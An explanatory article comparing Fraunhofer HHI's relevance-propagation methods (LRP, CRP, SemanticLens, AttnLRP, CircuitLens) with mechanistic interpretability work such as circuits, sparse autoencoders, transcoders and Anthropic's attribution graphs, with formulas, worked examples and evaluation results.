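# Layer-wise relevance propagation at Fraunhofer HHI compared with mechanistic interpretability

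## What does each approach explain?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output using millions or billions of numerical weights learned in training. Engineers can read every weight and still not know why the network gave a particular answer. Interpretability, or explainable AI, is the field that tries to find out why. One tradition in the field developed in Berlin around layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that divides a network's output into contributions from its inputs and internal parts. Another, mechanistic interpretability, developed at OpenAI and Anthropic and tries to recover the computations that produce the output.

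The Berlin work centres on the explainable AI group at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI), an applied research institute that also works on video and photonics. Wojciech Samek heads HHI's artificial intelligence department. His long-standing collaborator Klaus-Robert Müller runs the machine learning group at the Technical University of Berlin (TU Berlin) and co-directs the Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data (BIFOLD). They introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in July 2015 with four co-authors, including the first author, Sebastian Bach, who later published as Sebastian Lapuschkin.

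### Dividing up an output

A network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum, commonly one that leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation, and each layer's activations are the inputs to the next layer.

LRP starts once the network has made its prediction. It treats the output score as the relevance of the output neuron, then passes that relevance back one layer at a time until it reaches the pixels or words. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, gave this basic rule for the relevance of a neuron *i*:

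$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}} R_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of neuron *i*, $w_{ij}$ is the weight on its connection to neuron *j* in the layer above, and *k* runs over all the neurons that feed *j*. The fraction is *i*'s share of the total input to *j*.

For example, an output neuron with inputs 2 and 1 and weights 3 and −1 has products 6 and −1, so its output is 5. Each input's share is its product divided by the output, which gives 6/5 and −1/5. The neuron's relevance equals its output, so multiplying the shares by 5 gives the inputs relevances of 6 and −1. The negative score marks evidence against the output. If the neuron were in a hidden layer and received a relevance of 10 from the layer above, the same shares would give 12 and −2.

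The two scores add up to 5, the amount that went in. This property is called conservation. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the scores in a finished heatmap (a picture that colours each pixel by its relevance) add up to the network's output.

Many different divisions satisfy conservation, however, and Bach and colleagues defined LRP as a set of constraints with no single solution. Splitting the 5 in proportion to the absolute sizes of the products would give about 4.3 and 0.7. This conserves the total but counts the second input as support, even though it lowered the sum. Bach and colleagues used a rule of this kind as a counterexample. Another rule in their paper treats positive and negative products separately and, with a common setting, assigns the two inputs 10 and −5.

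When the products nearly cancel, the denominator also approaches zero and the shares become very large, so practitioners add a small stabilising term to the denominator. A stabiliser of 1 in the example above turns the scores into 5 and about −0.83, and some relevance is lost. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) found that this version produced their best heatmaps for one type of image classifier, even though it doesn't fully conserve relevance. Conservation only means that the scores add up, so a heatmap can have it and still be a poor guide to the model. They judged heatmaps by scrambling image regions in order of relevance, highest first, and measuring how fast the classifier's score fell. By this test, a steep fall is a sign of faithfulness, meaning that the explanation matches what the model computes.

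### The horse classifier

*Analyzing Classifiers* also reports the best-known finding in the LRP literature. It compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public set of 9,963 photographs covering 20 kinds of object. The Fisher vector classifier is an older design that condenses statistics about small image patches into one long vector and scores it with a linear model. The two performed almost equally well on horses, with an average precision of 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector model.

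In the heatmaps, the neural network's relevance lay on the horse, while nearly all of the older Fisher vector model's relevance lay on a copyright tag in the bottom-left corner of the picture. Similarly, for boats, the Fisher vector model's relevance fell mostly on the water.

In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) reported that the tag appeared in about one-fifth of the horse images. Cutting it out weakened the Fisher vector model's decision considerably but left the neural network's almost unchanged. Pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector model's answer from car to horse. When they grouped the heatmaps for horse images by similarity, they found four strategies, two of which relied on the tag, one in portrait images and the other in landscape images.

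Researchers had used the benchmark for years, and accuracy figures would never have exposed the model's reliance on the tag in its horse images. The heatmap highlighted the corner containing the tag, but the proof that the tag drove the decision came from removing it and pasting it elsewhere. Neither step showed which patch statistics registered the tag, or how the model combined them with whatever it had learned about actual horses. Lapuschkin and colleagues acknowledged this, writing that an ideal explanation "would extract the whole causal chain from input to output" and that nobody could yet provide one.

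### From neurons to circuits

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain that chain. Chris Olah, who coined the term, began the work at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. The founding statement was *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay by six authors who all worked at OpenAI at the time. It opened a series called Circuits in the online journal Distill. The plan was to study InceptionV1, an image classifier with around 10,000 neurons, one neuron at a time.

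Some neurons in InceptionV1 respond to curves at a particular angle. Olah and colleagues based their explanation of these neurons largely on the weights. They found that such a neuron receives strong positive weights from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer, laid out along the path of the curve, and negative weights from detectors facing the opposite way. They interpreted these weights as a procedure in which the neuron responds when short pieces of curve line up. To check this interpretation, they set the weights by hand to follow the procedure, and the artificial version behaved much like the original.

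They called such a structure a circuit, meaning a subgraph of the network made up of features and the weighted connections between them. A feature here is a direction in a layer's activations, often a single neuron. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods up to mid-2026, uses a broader definition in which nodes can be whole components and any flow of information between them counts as a connection. Under both definitions, a circuit is the part of a model's computational graph that carries out a particular behaviour. Researchers use it to describe the mechanism, which is the organised computation behind that behaviour.

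Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to interpret, because a connection between two neurons that each respond to five features could represent 25 relationships.

The programme moved on to language models at Anthropic. An early result explained how a small two-layer model can continue repeated text, for example by predicting C after the sequence A B C A B. One attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) copies information about each token to the position after it, so C's position holds information about B. A second head, working at the later B, uses that information to find C. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere then used sparse autoencoders to deal with polysemantic neurons. These are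 additional networks that rewrite a model's activations as a few active features, and by mid-2024 they worked on models with billions of parameters. Anthropic's attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another on a single prompt, followed in 2025.

Researchers can seldom tell what a large language model is doing from its weights alone, so mechanistic interpretability relies heavily on experiments. The standard one is activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with one from another input and measures how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the Louvre prompt and saves the activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt with one component's activation replaced by its saved Louvre value. If the answer shifts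 from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information about the landmark. Repeating the procedure across the model shows which components are involved. It does not pick out the components that handle language or grammar, because these are the same in both prompts. Zero ablation is a cruder variant that replaces the component's activation with zeros.

### Two functions with the same scores

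Two systems with different mechanisms can receive the same attribution. Suppose one system multiplies two numbers and another returns the smaller of the two. On the input (1, 1), both return 1. Neither function favours one input over the other, so an attribution that conserves the total and treats the inputs alike must give each of them 0.5 in both systems. On (2, 3), the systems return 6 and 2, a difference no one could have predicted from those scores.

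In both systems, setting either input to 0 reduces the output from 1 to 0. Each input therefore has an effect of 1, and the two effects sum to 2, while conserved relevance sums to 1. These results are consistent because relevance divides a single output between two inputs that are both needed, whereas each ablation attributes the entire loss to the input removed. The two measures differ even more for a third function, the maximum.

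| Function | Output on (1, 1) | Relevance, split equally | Drop when one input becomes 0 | Output on (2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 for either input | 6 |
| Minimum | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 for either input | 2 |
| Maximum | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 for either input | 3 |

When a function takes the maximum of two equal inputs, removing either one changes nothing because the other suffices. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same problem with AND and OR gates. Corrupting one part of an intact model at a time reveals every part of an AND gate but can miss both inputs to an OR gate; restoring one part of a corrupted model does the reverse. Real language models contain OR-like redundancy, such as backup attention heads that take over when an experimenter disables the usual ones.

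Zeroing an input also fails to distinguish multiplication from the minimum. Replacing the first 1 with a 2 does distinguish them, because multiplication then returns 2 while the minimum stays at 1. A causal effect is therefore one piece of evidence about a mechanism, and it may take several well-chosen interventions to identify the mechanism. Barez and colleagues make the same point about the field's own literature, noting that showing an intervention changes a behaviour is a much weaker claim than identifying the mechanism behind it.

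The toy case is a little unfair to LRP because it considers only each system's inputs and outputs, while LRP also uses the network's internal structure. A network can compute the minimum of *x* and *y* as *x* − max(0, *x* − *y*). On (1, 1) the second term is zero, and the basic rule with a stabiliser assigns all the relevance to *x*. Another network can compute the same minimum as (*x* + *y*)/2 − |*x* − *y*|/2, and there the rule gives each input 0.5. LRP scores therefore depend on how a network computes a function, although a reader could not recover the method from the scores alone.

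### Where the usual classification holds

Surveys generally classify heatmaps separately from circuits, as Barez and colleagues do. In their scheme, input attribution shows which inputs matter to a prediction but not how the model uses them. They count work as mechanistic only if it examines a model's internals and supports causal claims through interventions. They also warn that different attribution methods can explain the same prediction differently, and that some are insensitive to the model's parameters.

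This is right for the horse heatmap, which showed that the tag mattered but not how. LRP as a whole fits the scheme less well. It meets the first requirement because it assigns a relevance to every neuron it passes on its way to the pixels. It doesn't meet the second, because a backward pass changes nothing in the model, and the Berlin researchers' cutting and pasting changed only the picture. If someone used relevance to pick out neurons and then disabled them to see what happened, the combined procedure would qualify. Barez and colleagues allow for this, writing that attribution begins to overlap with mechanistic methods once researchers apply it to internal representations.

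Circuit researchers also use attribution methods. Patching every connection in a large model often takes too much computation, so they use attribution patching, a fast estimate of activation patching based on gradients (the rates at which the output changes with each activation). It can score all the connections between components with two forward passes and one backward pass, while a full search needs a separate run for each connection. Barez and colleagues list the technique under circuit discovery, although it produces attribution scores. They recommend checking such scores against measured intervention effects, and comparing rankings when the two are on different scales, such as when relevance sums to 1 and effects sum to 2. The classification works for individual claims and the evidence behind them, but it works badly for sorting research groups.

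Fraunhofer HHI's *Horses, Airplanes and the Question of What Explainable AI Actually Explains* (2025) divides the field's history into three periods. From 2012 to 2018, researchers explained individual predictions, with LRP heatmaps as the prime example. From 2018 to 2023, they studied how models function internally and which concepts they have learned, using tools such as concept relevance propagation, which extends LRP to individual neurons. Since 2023, they have aimed to understand the whole model systematically. Samek compares this task to certifying an Airbus A340-600, whose engineers must understand and document the function of more than four million parts.

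The institute's anniversary piece claims a little too much. It calls LRP the first general method for systematically explaining neural decisions, but *Analyzing Classifiers* itself cites earlier gradient-based and deconvolution techniques for explaining image classifiers. The anniversary piece also omits the Circuits work, although it describes the second period in terms Olah's group could have used. On the first period, though, HHI agrees with Barez and colleagues about what a heatmap explains.

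HHI uses the term "mechanistic" for its latest system in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025). SemanticLens represents each neuron as a vector in a searchable database and links it to training data and to the model's predictions. The system clearly examines the model's internals, but whether it identifies mechanisms in the stricter sense depends on what happens when someone intervenes on the neurons it describes.

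## How did HHI move from heatmaps to concepts and neurons?

SemanticLens builds on an earlier HHI method, concept relevance propagation (CRP), which Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues introduced in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022). They developed CRP because a heatmap shows where the important pixels are but not what the network recognised there. In one of their examples, a photograph of a spotted woodpecker called a Northern Flicker, the ordinary heatmap highlights the bird's head, especially its black eye and red stripe. It doesn't show whether the network used the stripe's colour, its shape or both, or how much the spotted feathers contributed. Heatmaps for other birds nearly always highlight the head or upper body too.

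### Following one channel

The networks in the study apply each learned pattern detector, or filter, at every position in the image. One filter's outputs across all positions form a channel, and CRP treats each channel as a possible concept. CRP adds one step to LRP's backward pass: at a chosen layer it keeps the relevance of the chosen channel, sets the rest to zero and then continues downwards. For a single channel *c*, the rule is:

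$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,\delta_{jc}\,R_j$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the amount that neuron *i* contributes to neuron *j*, and $z_j$ is the total that *j* receives. The term $\delta_{jc}$ is 1 if *j* belongs to channel *c* and 0 otherwise. Without this term, the formula is the basic LRP rule.

Suppose the output "dog" has a score of 10, which is passed back as relevance. At some hidden layer, a "fur" channel receives 6, an "eye" channel 3, and all other channels together 1. Keeping only the fur channel's relevance at that layer produces a heatmap whose pixels add up to 6. Because relevance is conserved, the heatmaps for all the channels add up to the ordinary one.

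For the woodpecker, CRP separated channels for dots, a red spot, black eyes and stripes. The dotted texture on the body was the most relevant feature for the prediction, although the ordinary heatmap drew attention to the head. Researchers can also trace relevance from one channel to channels in lower layers. In a photograph of a bee-eater, a channel for "animal on branch" drew on lower channels for horizontal wood and colourful feathers.

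### Choosing examples by relevance

Someone still has to work out what a channel encodes, usually by looking at the images that activate it most. Achtibat and colleagues instead look at the images in which the channel is most relevant to the prediction, because a channel can activate strongly without contributing to the prediction.

Four channels that respond to buttons illustrate the difference. On a photograph of a remote control, all four activated, but the two channels for round buttons had positive relevance while a channel for keyboard keys had negative relevance. On a photograph of a laptop, the signs were almost reversed. The network was using the channels to tell the two objects apart, but someone who looked only at activations might have merged them as duplicates.

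Relevance also helped to trace a flaw in ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. In a picture of a safe, several channels responded to a watermark. The images that activated these channels most suggested that they detected white strokes, while the images chosen by relevance showed that the network used them mainly for writing. To test the watermark's importance, Achtibat and colleagues set the 20 channels most relevant to it to zero, one after another. They concluded that the watermark helped the network, but that the network could recognise the safe without it. They then searched for other classes that relied on one of the channels, and found similar watermarks on pictures of whistles, mops, screws and can openers. They also found legitimate uses of the channel, such as recognising a puma's whiskers or a spider's web.

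The researchers also tested whether the explanations helped people. They trained two image classifiers, one of which had learned to rely on a black border around the picture. For each explanation method, 25 participants recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged whether the border had affected a prediction. Those who saw CRP explanations were right 89.1% of the time when it had and 72.6% of the time when it hadn't. Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method, came second with 74.9% and 52.6%. Integrated gradients, another heatmap method, came last with 53.7% and 49.7%, which is close to guessing. Yet participants who saw integrated gradients were the most confident, and participants rated CRP the least clear. Participants knew in advance which flaw to look for, so the study provides little evidence about whether the explanations help people find unknown flaws.

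### Searching a network with words

With CRP, a person has to look at the examples and name each channel. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* instead uses CLIP for this, a model that represents images and text as vectors in one shared space, so that a picture of a dog lies near the word "dog". For each neuron, SemanticLens goes back to selecting the images that activate it most, then uses CRP to crop away the irrelevant parts. CLIP turns each crop into a vector, and the average of these vectors is the neuron's position in the space. About 30 images per neuron were enough in the ImageNet tests. In a separate step, SemanticLens uses relevance to measure how much each neuron contributes to a prediction.

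A user can then type "watermark" and get the neurons whose vectors point in the direction most similar to the word's. The system labels each neuron with the closest term from a list, or leaves it unlabeled if no term fits better than an empty prompt. It can also compare two models by finding each neuron's nearest counterpart in the other model. In one ImageNet classifier, it found over a hundred neurons related to dogs but none for Angus or Hereford cattle.

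The HHI team also audited how the same classifier recognizes an ox. They listed valid concepts, such as curved horns, and spurious ones, such as palm trees, and checked which matched the neurons relevant to the class. Those neurons included ones for palm trees, carts and Indian people, presumably because many training photographs show oxen at work in India.

To test this, the team generated pictures that contained these things but no ox, and compared their "ox" scores with those of real ox photographs. The AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen ox photograph scores higher than a randomly chosen generated picture, was above 0.98 when each picture contained one spurious concept. It fell to 0.91 when pictures contained all three, and "ox" was among the classifier's top five answers for more than half of these. The team then audited 26 other classes, and in every one the classifier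 used some spurious or background concept, such as snow for "shovel".

The ox test changed the pictures, not the neurons, so it is good evidence that the background affects the answer but weaker evidence that the labelled neurons are responsible. The team did disable neurons in a skin cancer classifier, but this only slightly reduced its sensitivity to the artefacts they had flagged.

### Neurons with several meanings

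Polysemantic neurons are a problem for all of this work. If a neuron responds to two unrelated things, its CLIP vector is an average of both and may not be close to either. In the SemanticLens study, such neurons lowered the match between VGG-16, an older classifier, and the valid concepts on the study's lists.

HHI first tried splitting the neuron. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) took the 100 images that most activated a neuron and calculated how much each neuron in the layer below had contributed to each activation. They then grouped the images by these contributions, usually into two groups, and treated each group as a separate "virtual" neuron. For example, they split one neuron into a virtual neuron for lipstick and another for boars. PURE's groups contained more similar images, as measured by CLIP, than those from an earlier method that used activations, which vary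 with everything in the picture. But the user has to choose the number of groups, and the network itself still has only one neuron there.

Anthropic responded by no longer using neurons as the unit of analysis. A suspected cause of polysemanticity is superposition, which *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* describes as a network representing more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space. A sparse autoencoder is designed to recover those directions. Its first half converts a layer's activations into a much longer list of feature values, most of them zero, and its second half rebuilds the original activations from that list. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt activations and the use of too many features at once. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used a sparse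 autoencoder to decompose the 512 neurons in a small one-layer language model into more than 4,000 features.

Sparse autoencoders show which features are present at one point in a model, but they make it hard to follow a feature through the next MLP layer (a block of neurons that processes each token separately). Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that each feature is typically a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A transcoder avoids this problem by learning to predict the MLP layer's output from its input. Researchers can then replace the layer with the transcoder and calculate how one feature contributes to another.

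Transcoders seem to represent the model at least as well as sparse autoencoders do. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, trained both on an image generator and found that transcoders matched or slightly outperformed sparse autoencoders in accuracy for a given number of active features. The greater risk is that a transcoder gets the right output in a different way from the layer it imitates. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns that an explanation based on such a transcoder may fail on unfamiliar data. Anthropic uses a variant of transcoders for its attribution graphs, and its *Circuits Updates* (2026) shows that work on new kinds of sparse autoencoder also continues.

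### Training a model to be readable

OpenAI began with individual neurons. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) used GPT-4 to describe each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 and to score how well each description accounted for the neuron's behaviour. Just over 1,000 descriptions, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI named polysemantic neurons as one limitation, and noted that even a high-scoring description only recorded a correlation between text and activation.

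Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) changed the model itself in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. They then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple coding tasks while the rest of the model was held at its average activations. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models with the same overall performance.

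One task is to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative activation for single ones. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where the copied signal determines the closing mark.

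Another circuit decides whether to close one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model did make this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability, and this correct prediction is much stronger evidence for their explanation of the circuit than a plausible label would be.

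Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. Some nodes are still polysemantic, especially in circuits for harder tasks. The team also trained sparse models linked to an existing dense model, so that a change to a feature in one could carry over to the other. This worked well for quotation marks and less well in a second test. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people can interpret many of the remaining weights individually, which is far less often possible in dense models.

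HHI has so far used transcoders, which can be added to a model that people already use, although their features may misrepresent it. Weight-sparse training removes that uncertainty by replacing the model, which makes it impractical for the systems people most want to understand.

### WeightLens and CircuitLens

A transcoder produces thousands of features per layer, and researchers have to work out what they represent. The standard method, still close to OpenAI's from 2023, is to show a language model the texts that activate a feature most and ask it to describe the feature. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a paper from HHI, develops two alternatives using existing transcoders for the language models GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B.

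WeightLens finds the tokens that activate a feature without using a collection of texts or a second language model. It first compares the weights that activate the feature with the vector for every token in the model's vocabulary and keeps the tokens with unusually strong matches. Next, it looks for features in earlier layers with unusually strong connections to this one and adds their tokens to the list. Finally, it runs each token through the model on its own and keeps only those that activate the feature. It can also list the tokens that the feature makes more likely in the output, but it can't check these.

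One Gemma feature responds to the word "all", but its strongest direct matches were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. WeightLens found "all" through an earlier feature that responds to the word directly. The final check can also discard too much. Another feature responds to code that draws plots, and it receives strong input from an earlier feature for words such as "plots". WeightLens rejected those words because they don't activate the later feature in isolation. It kept "receptor", which is correct but covers only a small part of what the feature responds to.

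Many features depend on context in this way. WeightLens could describe 58.8% of features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma and 25.4% in Llama.

CircuitLens is for features that depend on context. It samples 100 texts across a feature's full activation range, so that one dominant meaning doesn't hide the others. For each text, it calculates how much every earlier token contributed to the feature through each attention head, and masks the tokens that contributed little. It can also let the model continue the text and use an attribution formula from circuit tracing to find which new tokens the feature influenced. One Gemma feature activates on "on" and certain verbs, which reveals little, but it mainly produces phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on".

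CircuitLens then groups the texts by circuit. It lists the earlier features and attention heads that contributed to each activation and puts texts with similar lists together, much as *PURE* did for images, but without fixing the number of groups. A language model describes each group and merges the descriptions into one. Features in Gemma's layer 7 had 4.5 groups on average, compared with 1.05 in layer 0. Some splits are too fine. For example, a feature for colours was split into white clothes and green or black containers.

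The HHI team compared the results with descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public database of features, and from MaxAct\*, an earlier method that uses the texts that activate a feature most strongly. The team scored them with FADE, a framework that HHI researchers had helped develop and that uses a language model as judge. Its clarity score is high if the judge can use the description to write new texts that activate the feature. Its purity score is high if the feature activates only on texts that fit the description.

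WeightLens had higher clarity than both baselines in all ten Gemma layers tested, for instance 0.71 against 0.50 for Neuronpedia and 0.53 for MaxAct\* in layer 21. Its purity was lower in all ten, because a short list of tokens misses the other contexts in which a feature activates. The results for CircuitLens depended heavily on the amount of text:

| Method (Gemma-2-2B) | Tokens of text | Clarity, layers 0 / 12 / 21 | Purity, layers 0 / 12 / 21 |
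|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLens | 24 million | 0.64 / 0.24 / 0.52 | 0.30 / 0.46 / 0.54 |
| CircuitLens with WeightLens | 24 million | 0.68 / 0.25 / 0.55 | 0.38 / 0.46 / 0.56 |
| CircuitLens | 2.3 billion | 0.82 / 0.27 / 0.56 | 0.71 / 0.54 / 0.62 |
| MaxAct\* | 2.3 billion | 0.49 / 0.17 / 0.39 | 0.60 / 0.53 / 0.64 |
| Neuronpedia | not stated | 0.57 / 0.14 / 0.36 | 0.57 / 0.53 / 0.64 |

The fairest comparison is between CircuitLens and MaxAct\* on the same 2.3 billion tokens. CircuitLens had higher clarity in every layer tested, and its purity was at least as high in the first seven layers but slightly lower in the last three. Every method did poorly on layer 12, where most features respond only to very specific patterns. CircuitLens is also slow. Analysing the inputs for 1,000 features takes about eight hours on one A100 graphics processor, so covering all of Gemma's roughly 400,000 transcoder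 features would take more than 3,000 hours.

FADE also has a faithfulness test, which strengthens, weakens or disables a feature and checks whether the described concept becomes more or less common in the model's output. No method scored above 0.15 in any layer, and most scores were below 0.07. Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute the low scores to redundancy, since other features can make up for the one that changed. They may well be right, but they haven't yet tested this by intervening on groups of features or whole circuits, as they suggest. For now, their descriptions are much better evidence of what activates a feature than of how it affects the output.

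## How much do relevance propagation and circuit tracing share in language models?

The attribution formula that CircuitLens takes from Anthropic's circuit tracing is close to one that LRP researchers already used. Both methods treat the same parts of the model as constants, then multiply an activation by a gradient. Those parts cause the basic LRP rule to fail on transformers, the type of network behind nearly all large language models.

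### Why transformers break the basic rule

The basic relevance propagation rule splits relevance among the terms of a sum and assumes the weights in the sum are fixed, but transformers also multiply and divide activations by other activations.

Most of the multiplying happens in attention. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token. It compares one token's query with the keys of the others, and a function called softmax turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head's output is the average of the values under those weights:

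$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad O = AV$$

*Q*, *K* and *V* hold the queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the dimension of a key vector. The attention weights *A* and the values *V* both depend on the input. The basic rule assigns all the relevance to *A* if it treats *V* as the fixed weights, and all of it to *V* if it treats *A* as fixed, so applying it both ways doubles the total. Gates, which multiply one signal by another inside the MLP layers of many recent models, cause the same doubling.

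Softmax poses a different problem because it turns a row of *N* zeros into weights of 1/*N*, so there is an output but no input to credit for it. Some early versions of LRP for transformers credited the inputs anyway. A score of zero could then receive relevance, and at the next step down the rule divided by that zero plus a tiny stabiliser. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) shows the result for a question about Mount Everest, where the relevances ran from about −10¹⁵ to 10¹⁵ and the heatmap looked like random noise.

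Normalisation layers divide a token's activations by their standard deviation or a similar measure of size. Doubling all the activations therefore leaves the output almost unchanged, and a gradient-based method attributes almost none of the output to the inputs.

In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) identified attention heads and normalisation as the main reasons gradient explanations of transformers are unreliable. They addressed this by treating the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants. Attention then becomes an ordinary weighted sum and normalisation becomes multiplication by a fixed number, so the basic rule works again. However, queries and keys receive no relevance, because none flows back through the attention weights. Later papers call this version CP-LRP, for conservative propagation.

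### The AttnLRP rules

AttnLRP, HHI's version, does send relevance through the attention weights. For the product of weights and values, it gives each side half:

$$R_{A_{ji}} = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp} + \varepsilon}\,R_{O_{jp}}$$

Here $A_{ji}$ is the weight that token *j* gives to token *i*, *p* runs over the entries of the value vector, and $\varepsilon$ is the usual stabiliser. The values receive the same expression, summed over *j* instead. For softmax, with scores $x_i$ going in and weights $s_i$ coming out, the rule is:

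$$R_{x_i} = x_i\Big(R_{s_i} - s_i\sum_j R_{s_j}\Big)$$

Relevance passes unchanged through the division in a normalisation layer. This gives the same result as holding the denominator constant, and Achtibat and colleagues proved that it follows from the linear approximation they use for their other rules.

Suppose an attention head gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25 to two tokens whose values are 4 and 8. The weighted values are 3 and 2, which sum to an output of 5. If the output's relevance is also 5, CP-LRP assigns 3 and 2 to the values and nothing to the attention weights. AttnLRP assigns 1.5 and 1 to the values and the same amounts to the attention weights. If the scores before softmax were 1.1 and 0, AttnLRP's softmax rule gives them relevance of about −0.41 and 0. The first is negative because raising the first token's score would shift attention away from the second token, which has the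 larger value, and lower the output.

The attention weights held 2.5 units of relevance, and the scores now hold −0.41. Achtibat and colleagues assign the difference to a bias term, a part of the output that no input accounts for, and count it as preserved. Arras, Puri and colleagues, also from HHI, say more plainly in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) that the rule doesn't conserve relevance between softmax's outputs and inputs, though they consider this justified. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that existing LRP methods for transformers also violate conservation because they ignore positional encoding, which supplies the order of the tokens.

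Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on models in use in 2024. They replaced tokens with a neutral value, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's confidence, where a larger area is better. On Wikipedia text with LLaMa 2-7b, AttnLRP scored 10.93, CP-LRP 7.85 and the best method outside the LRP family 9.79.

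Achtibat and colleagues also tested question answering with Mixtral 8x7b, which uses softmax to route tokens among several subnetworks. AttnLRP's most relevant token was inside the correct answer 96% of the time, compared with 50% for CP-LRP. However, AttnLRP's total positive relevance overlapped less with the answer (0.72) than that of AtMan (0.83), a method that suppresses attention to one token at a time. On an image classifier, AttnLRP's lead over CP-LRP almost disappeared when both used the same rule for reducing noise (6.19 against 6.06). They recommend bypassing softmax in vision models when speed matters.

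AttnLRP scores every neuron as it traces relevance back from the output, and the AttnLRP paper uses these scores to choose which neurons to change. The small language model Phi-1.5 answered "Arctic" when asked where ice bears live, and one highly relevant neuron responded to text about cold. Switching that neuron off and strongly amplifying another for sweets made the model place the bears in a candy store. This combination of relevance and intervention meets Barez and colleagues' definition of mechanistic work. The experiment is still weak evidence about the cold neuron, because amplifying the sweets neuron strongly enough might have changed the answer by itself.

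### Attribution graphs

Anthropic published its method in March 2025 in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues). The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from one layer of the model and writes to the outputs of that MLP layer and all later ones. Replacing the model's MLP layers with the transcoder gives a replacement model made of features.

To study one prompt, they add correction terms that make the replacement's activations and output match the original's exactly. They also hold the attention weights and the normalisation denominators at the values they had in the original run. The direct effect of one feature on another is then linear, and the edge from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* is:

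$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \left.\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial a_s}\right|_{\text{frozen}}$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation and $h_t$ is the target's total input before its activation threshold. If the source has an activation of 2 and the derivative is 1.5, the edge's weight is 3. The weights of all the edges into a target feature add up to $h_t$.

Ameisen and colleagues give the example of the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which an 18-layer model completes with "DAG". Their graph has three main paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word feed features that promote its initial in the right position, and these feed features that promote "DAG" as a whole. To check the graph, they reversed the sign of groups of features in the original model. Reversing the features for a word suppressed the features for its initial, and reversing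 those for either "Digital" or "Analytics" suppressed the group that promotes "DA". The word "National" had hardly any influence in the graph. They suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph can't show.

Without corrections, the replacement is only a rough copy of the original model. The largest replacement for the 18-layer model had 10 million features and predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. These cases were moderately hard, because the sample included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The corrected version used for the graphs always matches the original's output, so that match isn't evidence that it works the same way.

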